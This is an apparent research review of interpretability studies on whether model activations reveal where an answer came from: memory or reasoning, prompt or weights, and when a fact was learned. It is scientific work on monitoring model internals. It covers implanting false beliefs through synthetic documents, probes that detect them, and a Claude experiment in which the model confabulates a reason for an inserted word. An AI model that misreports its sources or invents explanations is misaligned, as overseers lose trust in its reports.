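Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether question length or wording could explain such a separation, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. In a first comparison, between competition maths and PopQA, question length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi therefore compiled 200 maths problems and 200 trivia questions of similar lengths, which lowered the AUROC for length to 0.66.

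On these 400 questions, a single direction reached an AUROC of 1.00, as good as a probe that could use all 1,024 activations in a layer. But a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.99. The direction got about one question wrong and the word classifier about sixteen. The activations may well carry information that the words don't, but this test is so easy that it could hardly show it.

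Hong and colleagues argue that their direction can't just reflect vocabulary, because it works in both English and Chinese. That rules out particular words, but the direction could still reflect subject matter, since a problem can be about maths in either language.

### Does the direction survive more training?

Developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If they have already built a monitor on the direction, they need to know whether it still works after this training.

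Nabi computed the direction separately in Qwen3-0.6B and in a public version of it trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.45 across the layers and fell to 0.17 near layer 15. The new direction still separated the two sets of questions with an AUROC of 1.00, so the activations still contained the information, but along a different direction.

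Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the direction barely rotated during training, by 5.75 degrees in Qwen3-1.7B and 4.86 degrees in Qwen3-4B. The original direction also still worked afterwards, with its accuracy in the smaller model going from 92.6% to 92.4%. Their training used the direction itself, rewarding varied answers on the reasoning side and penalizing those that moved towards the memory side. This raised maths scores compared with ordinary reinforcement learning (from 77% to 83% on one test for Qwen3-4B), so the direction is useful whatever it represents.

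Xia and colleagues did test this stability, although Nabi says they assumed it without testing it directly. The two results probably differ because the training did. Xia and colleagues used a very low learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whereas Nabi used a model trained by someone else and doesn't know what settings were used. The two studies also looked at different layers, since Xia and colleagues computed their direction only at the last one. Nabi doesn't report how well the old direction sorts questions in the new model, and at 63 degrees it might still sort them fairly well. For now, anyone relying on such a direction should check it again after each round of training.

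### The label describes the question

A more basic problem is that all these labels describe the question, not how the model reached its answer. "What is 7 × 8?" counts as reasoning, although a model has almost certainly stored the answer, and "Where was Marta Lindqvist born?" counts as memory even if the model infers the answer. A source report has to get these cases right. Training a model to mark its own steps as memory or reasoning would have the same problem if the labels came from the type of question.

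The problem is worse because the score depends only on the activations at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. If a model answers the same question twice, once from memory and once by working it out in writing, the score is the same both times.

Steering addresses part of the objection by showing that the direction affects what the model does, so it isn't just a by-product of the wording. But a direction that represented "this is a maths problem" could also improve maths scores, for instance by making the model more likely to set out a calculation.

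Hong and colleagues also selected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose scores disagreed with GPT-4o's grades. Steering towards the grade raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. But every answer started out wrong, so accuracy could only go up, and random guessing gets about 10% on questions with ten options.

Hong and colleagues' best evidence on whether the models recall or reason comes from GSM-Symbolic, which changes details such as the numbers in GSM8K problems. A model that has memorized the original answers should need reasoning for the variants but not for the originals. Pushing against the direction lowered accuracy more on the variants, and a slight push even improved accuracy on the originals a little. This fits the idea that the models recall some GSM8K answers, but it would also fit if the originals were easier. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't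 test what happens when a similar example is missing from the training text.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) disables parts of Qwen, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Disabling the parts it links to recall lowered factual precision by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling the parts it links to reasoning harmed multi-step inference about as much. The two kinds of task therefore seem to rely on partly different parts of the model, though the paper compares tasks rather than individual claims.

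### Comparing maths with maths

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to labelling whether an answer was recalled or reasoned, because it compared maths questions with other maths questions. It studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improves on some maths tests after reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers. This is probably because the model saw those tests in its original training and the extra training makes it retrieve the answers. Given only part of a question from one of these tests, Qwen can often complete it and produce the answer. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B showed no such memorization.

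They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the extra training and right afterwards. They compared these questions with stable ones, which they assumed the model answered by reasoning. A probe separated the two groups best at layer 20. When they reset the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 to their earlier values, accuracy on leaked questions from one test fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on stable questions barely changed. Resetting layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy by only 6 points.

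They also used the probe to audit for leaked test questions. When it flagged a question, they halved the activity of 50 neurons in layer 19. It flagged 79 of the 128 leaked questions, and accuracy on that set fell from 100% to 85%. It flagged none of the 100 questions in LiveMathBench, which the model had apparently not been trained on.

However, the label "leaked" is a guess based on how the model's answers changed, not on any training record. Training can also correct a wrong answer by improving how the model sets out its solution, which is how Yan and colleagues themselves explain the gains on LiveMathBench. They also selected the questions because training had fixed the model's answers to them, so undoing part of the training would be expected to hurt most on those questions.

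### The same question by two routes

To test whether activations differ between recall and reasoning, researchers would need a question that one model answers from memory and another by reasoning. They could invent a thousand people and train two copies of a model on different facts about them. The first copy's training data would state the town where each person was born. The second copy's would state the hospital where each person was born and, in a separate document, the town where that hospital is.

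| | Copy A reads | Copy B reads |
|---|---|---|
| People 1–500 | The birthplace | The hospital, and the hospital's town |
| People 501–1,000 | The hospital, and the hospital's town | The birthplace |

Both copies should then answer "Uppsala" to the same question, one by recalling it and the other by deriving it. If the researchers split the people at random, a classifier that uses only the words should score about 0.5. A probe that did much better on people it had not trained on would be detecting something about how the copy reached its answer. The researchers could then easily test whether Hong and colleagues' direction does the same.

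Each name should still appear equally often in both kinds of text, to control for familiarity, and the copies should be about equally confident in their recalled and derived answers. The copies must also be able to combine the two facts without writing them down, which small models may often fail to do.

They would also have to verify that each copy took the intended route, and a probe isn't enough for that. Merin (2026) shows why in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, using prompts that ask Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country where a certain city is located. The model has to work out the country without writing its name. Merin replaced the part of the activations that represents the country with the corresponding part from another prompt. At the last token of the city's name, this changed the answer to the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part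 did. At a later token, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy, but replacing the activations there had no effect.

The same test would work for the hospital. Replacing it with a hospital in another town should change the birthplace the model gives only if the model derived that birthplace from the hospital rather than recalling it.

Some of the materials already exist. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides pairs of models in two sizes, with one billion and eight billion weights. Both models in a pair were trained on the same ordinary text, but one was also trained on biographies, book passages and test questions, each inserted a random number of times between 0 and 256. Researchers therefore know exactly how many times each question appeared in each model's training data. However, there is no guarantee that the model trained only on the ordinary text can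 derive the answers.

Wei and colleagues did find one sign in the models' behaviour of how they reached their answers. They used WinoGrande, a test in which changing a word or two of a sentence can reverse the correct answer. Models trained on one version of a sentence did worse on the other version than on entirely new sentences. A model that worked out its answers should not have this trouble, so these models were probably repeating the answer they had memorised.

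### Memorization in the weights

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, started from the weights, so they didn't have to sort questions at the outset. They used the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Curvature is high in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply. Average curvature is high for directions that help with many texts and low for a direction used for one memorized passage, because changing the weights in that direction strongly affects the loss on that passage but hardly affects it on others.

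To use this, they split a matrix of weights $W$ into simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j.$$

Each piece responds to one pattern $v_j$ in the incoming activations and produces one pattern $u_i$ in the output, with strength $C_{ij}$. $\mu_j$ measures the average strength of the incoming pattern, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. In three late layers of OLMo 2 7B, Merullo and colleagues kept the pieces with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They measured how much of the original performance remained.

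| Task | Performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Maths with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Facts from stored knowledge | 74–86% |
| Facts from a supplied document | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Arithmetic is closer to recall than to logic here. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model's reasoning matched the original's word for word up to the final sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. Word problems that the other studies count as "reasoning" therefore seem to combine a plan with a calculation, and in this case the edit damaged only the calculation. The model may not have memorized its sums, though, because low-curvature weights might also hold precise mechanisms that few tasks use, as Merullo and colleagues point out.

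The edit also generally reduced accuracy more on kinds of fact that appear less often in text. Accuracy on which city is a country's largest hardly changed, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%. A detector based on curvature might therefore misclassify a very common fact as reasoning, which would bring back the problem of fame.

The edit shows what a whole task depends on but doesn't label single answers. The same pieces can be measured one text at a time, though. At layer 22, memorized passages activated the flattest half of the pieces 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. Researchers could use the two copies of the model described above to test whether these pieces activate more strongly when "Uppsala" is recalled than when it is derived.

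Merullo and colleagues asked trivia questions with and without the relevant Wikipedia page, and the edit did much less harm when the model could read the answer. This comparison is the closest to a source report. It is also a cleaner test than comparing maths with trivia, because the question stays the same and only the source of the answer changes.

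## Reading activations for prompt versus weights, and for when a fact was learned

A model with a Wikipedia page in its context may still answer from its weights. The answer shows which source the model used only when the two disagree. For example, if an obituary in the context gives Marta Lindqvist's birthplace as Gävle but the model learned Uppsala in training, the town it names shows which source it used.

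### When the prompt contradicts the weights

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) used such conflicts to train probes in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*. They asked four open models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, to complete simple facts, and took each model's answer as its stored knowledge whether or not it was true. They then gave the model a prompt that contradicted its answer. For example, one prompt stated that Goodreads is owned by Microsoft and then began the same sentence again. A model that continued with "Microsoft" had followed the context, and one that continued with "Amazon" had used its weights. They discarded all other answers. For the false claims, they chose names to which the model assigned very low probability, so that it would rarely produce them from its weights.

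The best probe was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. It read Pythia-1.4B's activations at the end of phrases like "is owned by". All the probes were tested on kinds of fact they had not been trained on. As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained probes on the first token of the prompt, which comes before the false claim. Those probes scored at chance, as expected.

However, the control doesn't rule out that a probe could beat chance by detecting how familiar the name is. All four models stuck to their stored knowledge more often when the subject was common in a large collection of training text, and the first token usually holds only a piece of the name.

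### What decides the winner

A probe trained on conflicts between the prompt and the weights may learn any of the many factors that affect which one the model follows. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with up to 32 billion weights on prompts that made a false claim, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about it. Larger models generally gave the memorized answer more often. Seventeen of the models also gave it more often for frequently mentioned countries, but this effect vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also finds that models are less likely to follow the context on popular subjects. How often editors had revised the fact made no difference.

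Models sometimes appear to trust the context only because they don't know the answer. The smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test even when the prompt contained no false claim, so they had no knowledge from training that could conflict with the context.

The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as any of this, so a probe that works on one template may fail on another. In Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed the rate of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points (the abstract gives 80 as the maximum). In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens of prose about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised the rate of context answers from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same text often lowered it.

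In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested whether a model uses one thing a probe can read, how authoritative a claim sounds. Qwen2.5-7B followed the context about 90% of the time when claims were worded like "The grass is definitely purple", but only 14% of the time when the prompt called the same claim an unverified rumor.

They found a direction for authority by difference in means, using prompts in which the claim was true, so that there was no conflict for the direction to pick up. Then they took pairs of conflicting prompts, one authoritative and one not, and swapped how far the activations extended along that direction. For the low-authority prompt, the new activations were

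$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,\hat{s},$$

where $h_L$ is the original list, $\hat{s}$ is the direction with length 1, and $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the positions of the two prompts along it. They made the opposite swap in the high-authority prompt, and repeated both at eight layers.

Shih and colleagues report that this reproduced 68% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 30% in OLMo 2 7B. These figures add the effects of the two swaps together, so the total would be 200% if the direction accounted for the whole effect. The average swap reproduced 34%, 28% and 15%. Swaps along random directions did almost nothing, so the models do use this direction, but it accounts for well under half of the effect.

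They also give a good example of information that a probe can read and the model may not use. A direction learned from facts about states distinguished high from low authority in facts about countries almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, and the same held in reverse. Yet swapping along it changed the models' choices by at most 4 percentage points, where the wording itself changed them by 45 to 49. (These swaps were at one layer at a time, which has a smaller effect in the grass experiment too, so the contrast is somewhat exaggerated.)

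### When both sources give the same answer

Usually the obituary in the prompt and the model's weights agree, so we can't tell from the answer "Uppsala" which one it came from. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover this case. A probe trained on conflicts between the two might rely on signs of conflict, which are absent when they agree.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by making only one source available at a time. They chose a name in a Wikipedia passage and tested in three ways whether the model could supply it without the passage. If any of the tests succeeded, they deleted the name from the passage, so that the model had to get it from its weights. If all three failed, they left the name in and deleted a different one, so that both kinds of passage had something missing. Each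 prompt ended with a cue for the model to complete with the name. (A passage without the name can still contain clues to it, so some of the answers labelled as stored knowledge may be reconstructions.)

Their probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.93 at the first token of the answer, and up to 0.96 at the end of the name, on three models with seven to eight billion weights. Macro-F1 resembles accuracy but gives both classes equal weight. Classifiers that used only the text of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68.

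Those classifiers leave one shortcut unchecked. In this training data, an answer from the context is always a name that appears in the prompt, and an answer from the weights is always one that doesn't. A probe could succeed by detecting that the model is repeating a word. The text classifiers never saw the answer, so they couldn't use this. Brink and colleagues' further tests help to show how much it matters:

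| What the prompt contained | Result |
|---|---|
| A known fact's question and an unrelated passage | Classed as stored knowledge 92% of the time |
| An unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer | Score of 0.72, where chance is 0.5 |
| A known fact's question and a passage that states the fact | Classed as context 87% of the time |
| A claim that contradicts stored knowledge | Macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81 |

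The first row shows that the probe detects more than the presence of a passage. The second suggests that repetition makes the probe somewhat less accurate. A more complex probe did far worse on that second row, scoring 0.54.

The third row matters most for source reports. Brink and colleagues conclude that models prefer the passage when either source would do. That may be right, but they had no independent evidence of which source the models used for those answers, and a probe for repeated words would give the same result. In the last row, the answer shows which source the model used. The probe beat Tighidet and colleagues' method there (0.64 to 0.76) even though it wasn't trained on conflicts, but it scored well below the 0.9 or more that it reached on the kind of data it was trained on.

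The probe's output predicts errors. When the passage was irrelevant and the model needed its stored knowledge, mistakes were up to 70% more common among answers that the probe classed as coming from context. The probe therefore detects something about how the model handles the passage, although it is uncertain exactly what its output means when the passage and stored knowledge agree.

There may also be no single right label in that case, since either source alone might have been enough to produce the answer. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) studies a different question, how models produce their own reports about such answers, by changing a model's activations between the answer and the report.

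### Comparing activations with and without the document

Yu and colleagues approached the problem of agreeing sources by running the model twice, once with the document and once without. They call the method Computational Reality Monitoring, after the human theory. The idea is that a document the model has already learned should change its activations differently from a new one. At each chosen layer $\ell$, they compute

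$$\text{shift}_\ell = (h_\ell^{c} - h_\ell^{0}) \cdot v_\ell,$$

where $h_\ell^{c}$ and $h_\ell^{0}$ are the activations at the last token with and without the document, and $v_\ell$ is the direction in which this difference varies most from one passage to another. A simple classifier then combines the shifts from 10 to 23 layers, along with a few measures of the output that add almost nothing.

In the tests, nine models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families continued 250 short Wikipedia passages. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to 0.95 for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. Standard methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored at most 0.60.

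However, the classifier learned to detect whether a passage was in the training text. Every passage was also in the context, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't establish whether the model used its training or the context. Much of the signal is also available without the comparison. A classifier that used only the model's activations for the passage averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for the full method, and outperformed the full method on both Llama models.

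The labels have a worse problem. The passages labeled as training text come from Wikipedia before March 2017, and those labeled as new come from after February 2018, so a classifier could separate them by how recent their subjects are. And since all nine models came out in 2024, their developers had very probably trained them on plenty of Wikipedia text from after 2018, including many of the passages labeled as new. The AUROC may then measure an article's age more than whether the model had seen it. Yu and colleagues matched the two groups by topic, which changed the AUROC by less than 0.06 in three models, but articles on the same topic can still differ in age.

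The method also worked on book excerpts (0.84 to 0.97), but the two groups come from different books and so may differ in subject and style. On a third benchmark, MIMIR, its score fell to between 0.49 and 0.55, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues say this is because MIMIR takes its two groups from different collections of text, which hides the signal. That seems backwards, because a difference between collections should make the groups easier to separate. The failure would make more sense if MIMIR's groups were closely matched, leaving no difference in date or subject for the classifier to find.

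Yu and colleagues also fitted the directions $v_\ell$ on 100 of the 250 passages and then scored all 250, including those 100. This probably matters little for the main results, because finding the direction of greatest variation doesn't require labels. But they tried another version using the difference in means between old and new passages, which does require labels, and reported AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98 in three models. With thousands of numbers per passage and only 100 passages, such a direction would partly separate those 100 even if the labels were random. They couldn't have detected this with their shuffled-label check, because it left the features unchanged.

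(The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.78 in the main results and 0.96 in a later comparison that used the same kind of direction at all 32 layers.)

Comparing activations with and without a document is still a reasonable idea, and Wei and colleagues' Hubble models offer better test material. They come in pairs, and only one model in each pair was trained on certain passages. Researchers could run the comparison on the same passage in both models, so that the passage's date or subject could not explain a difference between them. To find out which source a model's answer depended on, they would then have to change the document and see whether the answer changed too.

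### When the model learned a fact

When an answer comes from the weights, the user may still want to know where the model learned it. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) investigates one part of that history, namely when the model learned about something.

They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented one, such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it already knew. For example, a training question might be when sjdhf was born, with the answer "1st century BC". They split the people into six groups and trained Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes through each group's examples. Then they recorded the model's activations on a question that wasn't used in training, such as what "sjdhf" means.

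Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged the activations for each group and projected the averages onto a plane. The six points lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training. Four separate training runs, each with different invented names, gave roughly parallel lines. The researchers suspect that this direction already existed in the original model, since six rounds of training on random names would be unlikely to create the same direction each time.

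Probes could also identify when the model had learned individual names. They distinguished names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, on names they had not been trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. With more natural invented names such as "prickly cyan mouse" and more varied sentences, accuracy was about 80%. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion weights. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was about 85% when training changed only a small set of added weights. When the researchers mixed all six groups together from the start, the probes' accuracy fell to chance.

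Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained a model to report which stage a name came from. They used a simpler model that had gone through two stages instead of six, and trained it on the correct answers, "A" or "B", for 6,400 names from each stage. On names it had not been asked about before, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Here the model reported the source of stored knowledge, and training made its reports accurate. It couldn't rely on plausibility, as the newspaper reader does, because a random string gives no hint of the training stage it came from. The model had to use something the earlier training had left behind. But it had only two options to choose from, and the question was about the name as a whole rather than a particular fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also don't claim that models use this information in ordinary conversation.

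### What recency says about a source

The direction mainly reflects when the model last encountered a fact, so a fact it first learned long ago can look new. When the researchers trained the six-stage model on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, and the order of the neighbouring groups sometimes reversed.

Training on one group's examples 15 times instead of five also moved that group further towards the recent end. A name the model saw often some time ago might therefore look like one it saw a few times recently. The direction that separates names the model has seen from names it has never seen also puts the six groups in the right order. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that Ferrando and colleagues' signal for known and unknown names may be part of the same thing, or that both may reflect some form of confidence.

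They tested the simplest version of that last explanation by matching early and late names on seven measures of the model's output, including how spread out its predictions were, and then on six statistics of the activations. In both cases, only two of the last ten tokens had a larger drop in accuracy than an equally small random sample produced. At most positions, matching on the variety and certainty of 20 sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points. Confidence seems to explain some of the signal, but not most of it.

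To see how long the signal lasts, the researchers trained the six-stage model for another 30 passes through all the groups mixed together. Accuracy at distinguishing first-stage names from last-stage names fell from over 90% to about 63% for the random names, and from about 80% to 60% for the natural ones, with nearly all of the drop in the first few passes. Surprisingly, some signal survived even though all the names were by then equally recent. But 60% accuracy is too low to reliably tell when the model learned a particular name. Developers also usually shuffle the text used for most of training, so most well-known facts appear throughout.

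The most serious limit for source reports is that the signal is tied to a person's name rather than to individual facts about them. In a further experiment, every person appeared in two stages, with different questions in each, such as birth date in one and occupation in the other. Probes could identify the stage that contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training they could not identify it at all.

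Suppose a developer updates a model with recent news, including an article about Marta Lindqvist's school and her father's job. The activations might show that the model had seen her name recently. They would show this whether the model had read her birthplace in the update, learned it years earlier or inferred it from the article, so recency can't distinguish recall from reconstruction. Recency could help narrow down the source if the developer knows what each stage of training contained and her name appeared in only one. To identify the specific document, the developer would probably have to include document names in the training.

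### Facts that developers implant

Developers sometimes deliberately add false facts to a model, to test it or to control what it believes. The model learns these facts late, in a concentrated burst and from artificial documents, so they should be among the easiest to distinguish from what it learned in its original training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how closely such facts come to resemble ordinary knowledge. For each false fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, and the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

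A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classed most of the implanted false facts as true and the real facts they replaced as false, except when the implanted claim was absurd. Stating the false fact in the prompt had much the same effect, so this kind of truth probe doesn't distinguish claims in the prompt from claims in the weights either.

A stricter test gave a different result. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had left alone. They trained probes on 59 topics to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on the remaining topic. The probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

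Slocum and colleagues required probes to classify true implanted facts as true, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting recent training or artificial documents. They cite the training-order result as a reason for this choice. When they removed the true implanted facts, the probes could use such signs and caught more of the falsehoods, but all the falsehoods about the latest events and some of the others still passed as ordinary knowledge.

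This result is compatible with the 90% accuracy for early and late names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their probes on thousands of names and only to distinguish the training stage, whereas these probes had at most 60 topics and also had to classify ordinary falsehoods. Nobody has yet trained a probe on many implanted and many original facts, matched for plausibility and frequency, with origin as the only label.

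Even where the probes succeeded, they may have detected something other than disbelief or a memory of the source. One of them relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The artificial documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

The models themselves made little use of whatever difference there was. Slocum and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. It then gave answers based on the implanted facts only slightly less often. Training on the documents changed the model's answers even though the original Llama model rated most of them as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents that opened with a warning to that effect.

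## What a model consults when it reports a source

A difference in a model's activations helps the user only if the model's source report depends on it. When a model reports that its answer came from a document, the report could be based on a trace that answering left in the activations. The model could instead be inferring afresh where such an answer would plausibly come from, like the reader who credits a claim to the left-wing newspaper. To tell these apart, researchers have to change the trace while holding constant everything else the model could use to infer the source.

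### Changing the cache between the answer and the question

The experiments in *Context or Knowledge* (October 2026) do this by altering what a model has stored about a conversation. They make the change after the model answers but before anyone asks it for the source. As a model reads, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, in what researchers call the key-value cache. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to determine how much of each earlier token's value to draw in. This process, called attention, makes the numbers cached for the question "What is the capital of France?" depend on the document before it.

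The researchers used 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. They put a one-sentence document before each question. For the capital of France, the document could give the right answer, state that the capital was Tokyo, give the capital of Canada, or mention snow. They told the model to use the document if it was relevant, even if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, and otherwise to answer from that knowledge. The model then had to name its source as "context" or "knowledge". They tested OLMo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, with the Qwen models' written reasoning switched off.

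| How the model might produce the report | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It re-reads the document when asked | Changing the document after the answer changes the report | No report changed |
| It judges the answer against its stored knowledge | The same answer always gets the same report | "Paris" got either report, depending on the cache |
| It reads a trace left by answering | Copying the cache of the question and answer from another run brings that run's report along | Every report changed |

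To test whether models re-read the document when they report a source, the researchers had each model read that the capital was Tokyo and answer "Tokyo". They then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada. All four models still said "context" every time, although they could quote the replacement document when asked. When a model had answered "Paris" from its own knowledge, inserting a document that said "Paris" never changed its reported source from "knowledge" to "context".

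Checking the answer against stored knowledge can't by itself explain even the unedited runs. The models said "context" for "Paris" after a supporting document and "knowledge" for "Paris" after an irrelevant one, though the answer and the weights were the same. A model could still do this by checking the answer against both the document and its own knowledge.

The next experiment rules out that combination. The researchers took two runs with the same question and the same answer, "Paris", but different documents. They copied the keys and values for the question and answer from one run (the donor) into the other (the recipient), without changing the recipient's document or any other text. The recipient's report switched to match the donor's every time, in all four models and in both directions. Copying from a run with the same kind of document did not change the report.

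Results of exactly 0% and 100% are rare in this field, and these partly reflect which runs the researchers kept. They used only runs in which the model's answer and original report matched what was expected for that document. This excluded at most 8% of runs in most conditions, and 18% to 19% in one condition for OLMo-3-7B. The selection makes it easier to attribute a change to the edit, but it means the study doesn't measure how often source reports are right. The researchers also used only one wording of the source question. When they used Wikipedia paragraphs instead of single sentences, 97% to 100% of reports followed the transplanted cache.

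### A small part of the cache carries the report

The researchers also looked in the two smaller models for the part of the cache that affects the reports. They computed a difference in means by subtracting the average values after an irrelevant document from those after a supporting one. Adding or subtracting three times this difference reversed 99% to 100% of the reports, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. But the difference at its natural size reversed between 0% and 43%, depending on the model and document, so steering at three times that size exaggerates what normally happens.

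A second test avoids the exaggeration. The researchers again copied the donor's cache into the recipient, but then put back the recipient's component along the fitted direction. For the values this gives

$$v' = v_D + \left(\langle v_R, u\rangle - \langle v_D, u\rangle\right)u,$$

where $v_D$ and $v_R$ are the donor's and recipient's values, $u$ is the direction with length 1, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the dot product. They did the same for the keys, with an adjustment to keep each key's length unchanged.

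When the researchers put back this one component, the transplant reversed only 1.1% of reports in OLMo-3-7B and none in Qwen3-8B. Copying only that component, without amplifying it, reversed 98% and 100% of reports, respectively. As a control, the researchers put back other components that accounted for about as much of the difference between the runs, and the transplant still reversed 100% and 95% of reports.

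### What the trace might record

These experiments show that the report depends on a trace, but not that the trace records which source the answer used. The trace could instead record that the context contains a document relevant to the question, a possibility *Context or Knowledge* explicitly leaves open.

The position of the trace makes the second reading quite plausible. In three of the four models, copying the cache for the question alone reversed 75% to 100% of reports between runs with the same answer, while copying the cache for the answer alone reversed at most 3%. The model computes the question's part of the cache before it writes any of the answer. Much of the trace is therefore already there before there is an answer for it to describe. (The model may also have settled on a source by then, in which case the trace could still record the choice.)

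The model could have answered every question in the study without help. When the document said that the capital was Paris, the model would have said "Paris" anyway. It reported "context", which the study counts as the expected report, but the study did not test whether the answer depended on the document. If the trace only records that a relevant document is present, a model that had already learned Marta Lindqvist's birthplace would report the obituary as its source whenever the obituary was in the prompt.

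In another experiment, the researchers added the same directions while the model was answering, with instructions that favoured the source opposite to the one they steered towards. Steering towards memory switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document's claim to the model's own knowledge. Steering towards the document switched 85% and 73% the other way. Random directions switched 24% of OLMo-3-7B's answers towards the document, but at most 4% in every other case. The directions therefore affect which source the model uses. But a signal that meant "this document is relevant" should have the same effect, since a model is more likely to follow a document it treats as relevant.

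The researchers also kept the document the same but changed the instruction, telling the model either to follow the document or that the document might be wrong. For 48% of the facts with OLMo-3-7B and 78% with Qwen3-8B, the model switched sources as instructed and its reports matched. So the presence of a relevant document doesn't determine the report by itself. However, the model had other evidence about its source, because its answer also changed, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and the instruction was still in the context when the model was asked for its source.

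The answer's plausibility may also still affect the report. Copying the question's cache from a run with a neutral document changed Qwen3-32B's report to "knowledge" 96% of the time when its answer was true, but only 26% when it was false. The model may be less likely to report "knowledge" for an answer as implausible as "Tokyo", or the answer's part of the cache may retain more of the trace when the answer came from the document.

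The models had only two labels to choose from, whatever the trace records. The label "knowledge" covers a birthplace the model recalled, one it inferred from Lindqvist's school and her father's job, and one it guessed from her surname.

### A word that the model did not choose

An earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude models examined a different source, the model's own intention. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gave the model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and asked what word came to mind. Lindsey then used prefilling, which means writing part of a model's reply for it, to replace the answer with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident, the models typically said it was an accident.

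Lindsey then repeated the test with the concept of bread injected into the model's activations at the sentence preceding the inserted reply. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. In one case the reason was so strange that the model retracted it. In the human theory's terms, the injection imitated the traces of mental work that mark a thought as one's own.

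The timing and the content of the injection both mattered. Injecting the concept after the inserted word had no similar effect, so it wasn't enough for the model to have the concept of bread in its activations when it answered. Lindsey also injected concepts that didn't match the inserted word, to check that the model wasn't just reacting to being disturbed.

The paper graphs the effect without stating its size, so it is hard to say how often the injection worked. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other models showed smaller ones. For each model, Lindsey used the injection strength and layer that gave the largest effect over 50 pairs of sentences and words, so a typical setting would give a smaller effect. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a separate test, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name an injected concept. Injection worked best about two-thirds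 of the way through the model in that test and slightly over halfway in the inserted-word test, which suggests that the two tests rely on different mechanisms.

Lindsey contrasts two ways the model could judge the inserted word. It could work out afresh what it would have said, or consult what it had been about to say. The result rules out a judgment based only on the words. It favours the second way, but not decisively, because a fresh calculation would also draw on the stored activations for the sentence, which now contained a representation of bread. Lindsey acknowledges a spectrum between the two ways.

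### Testing intentions in the cache

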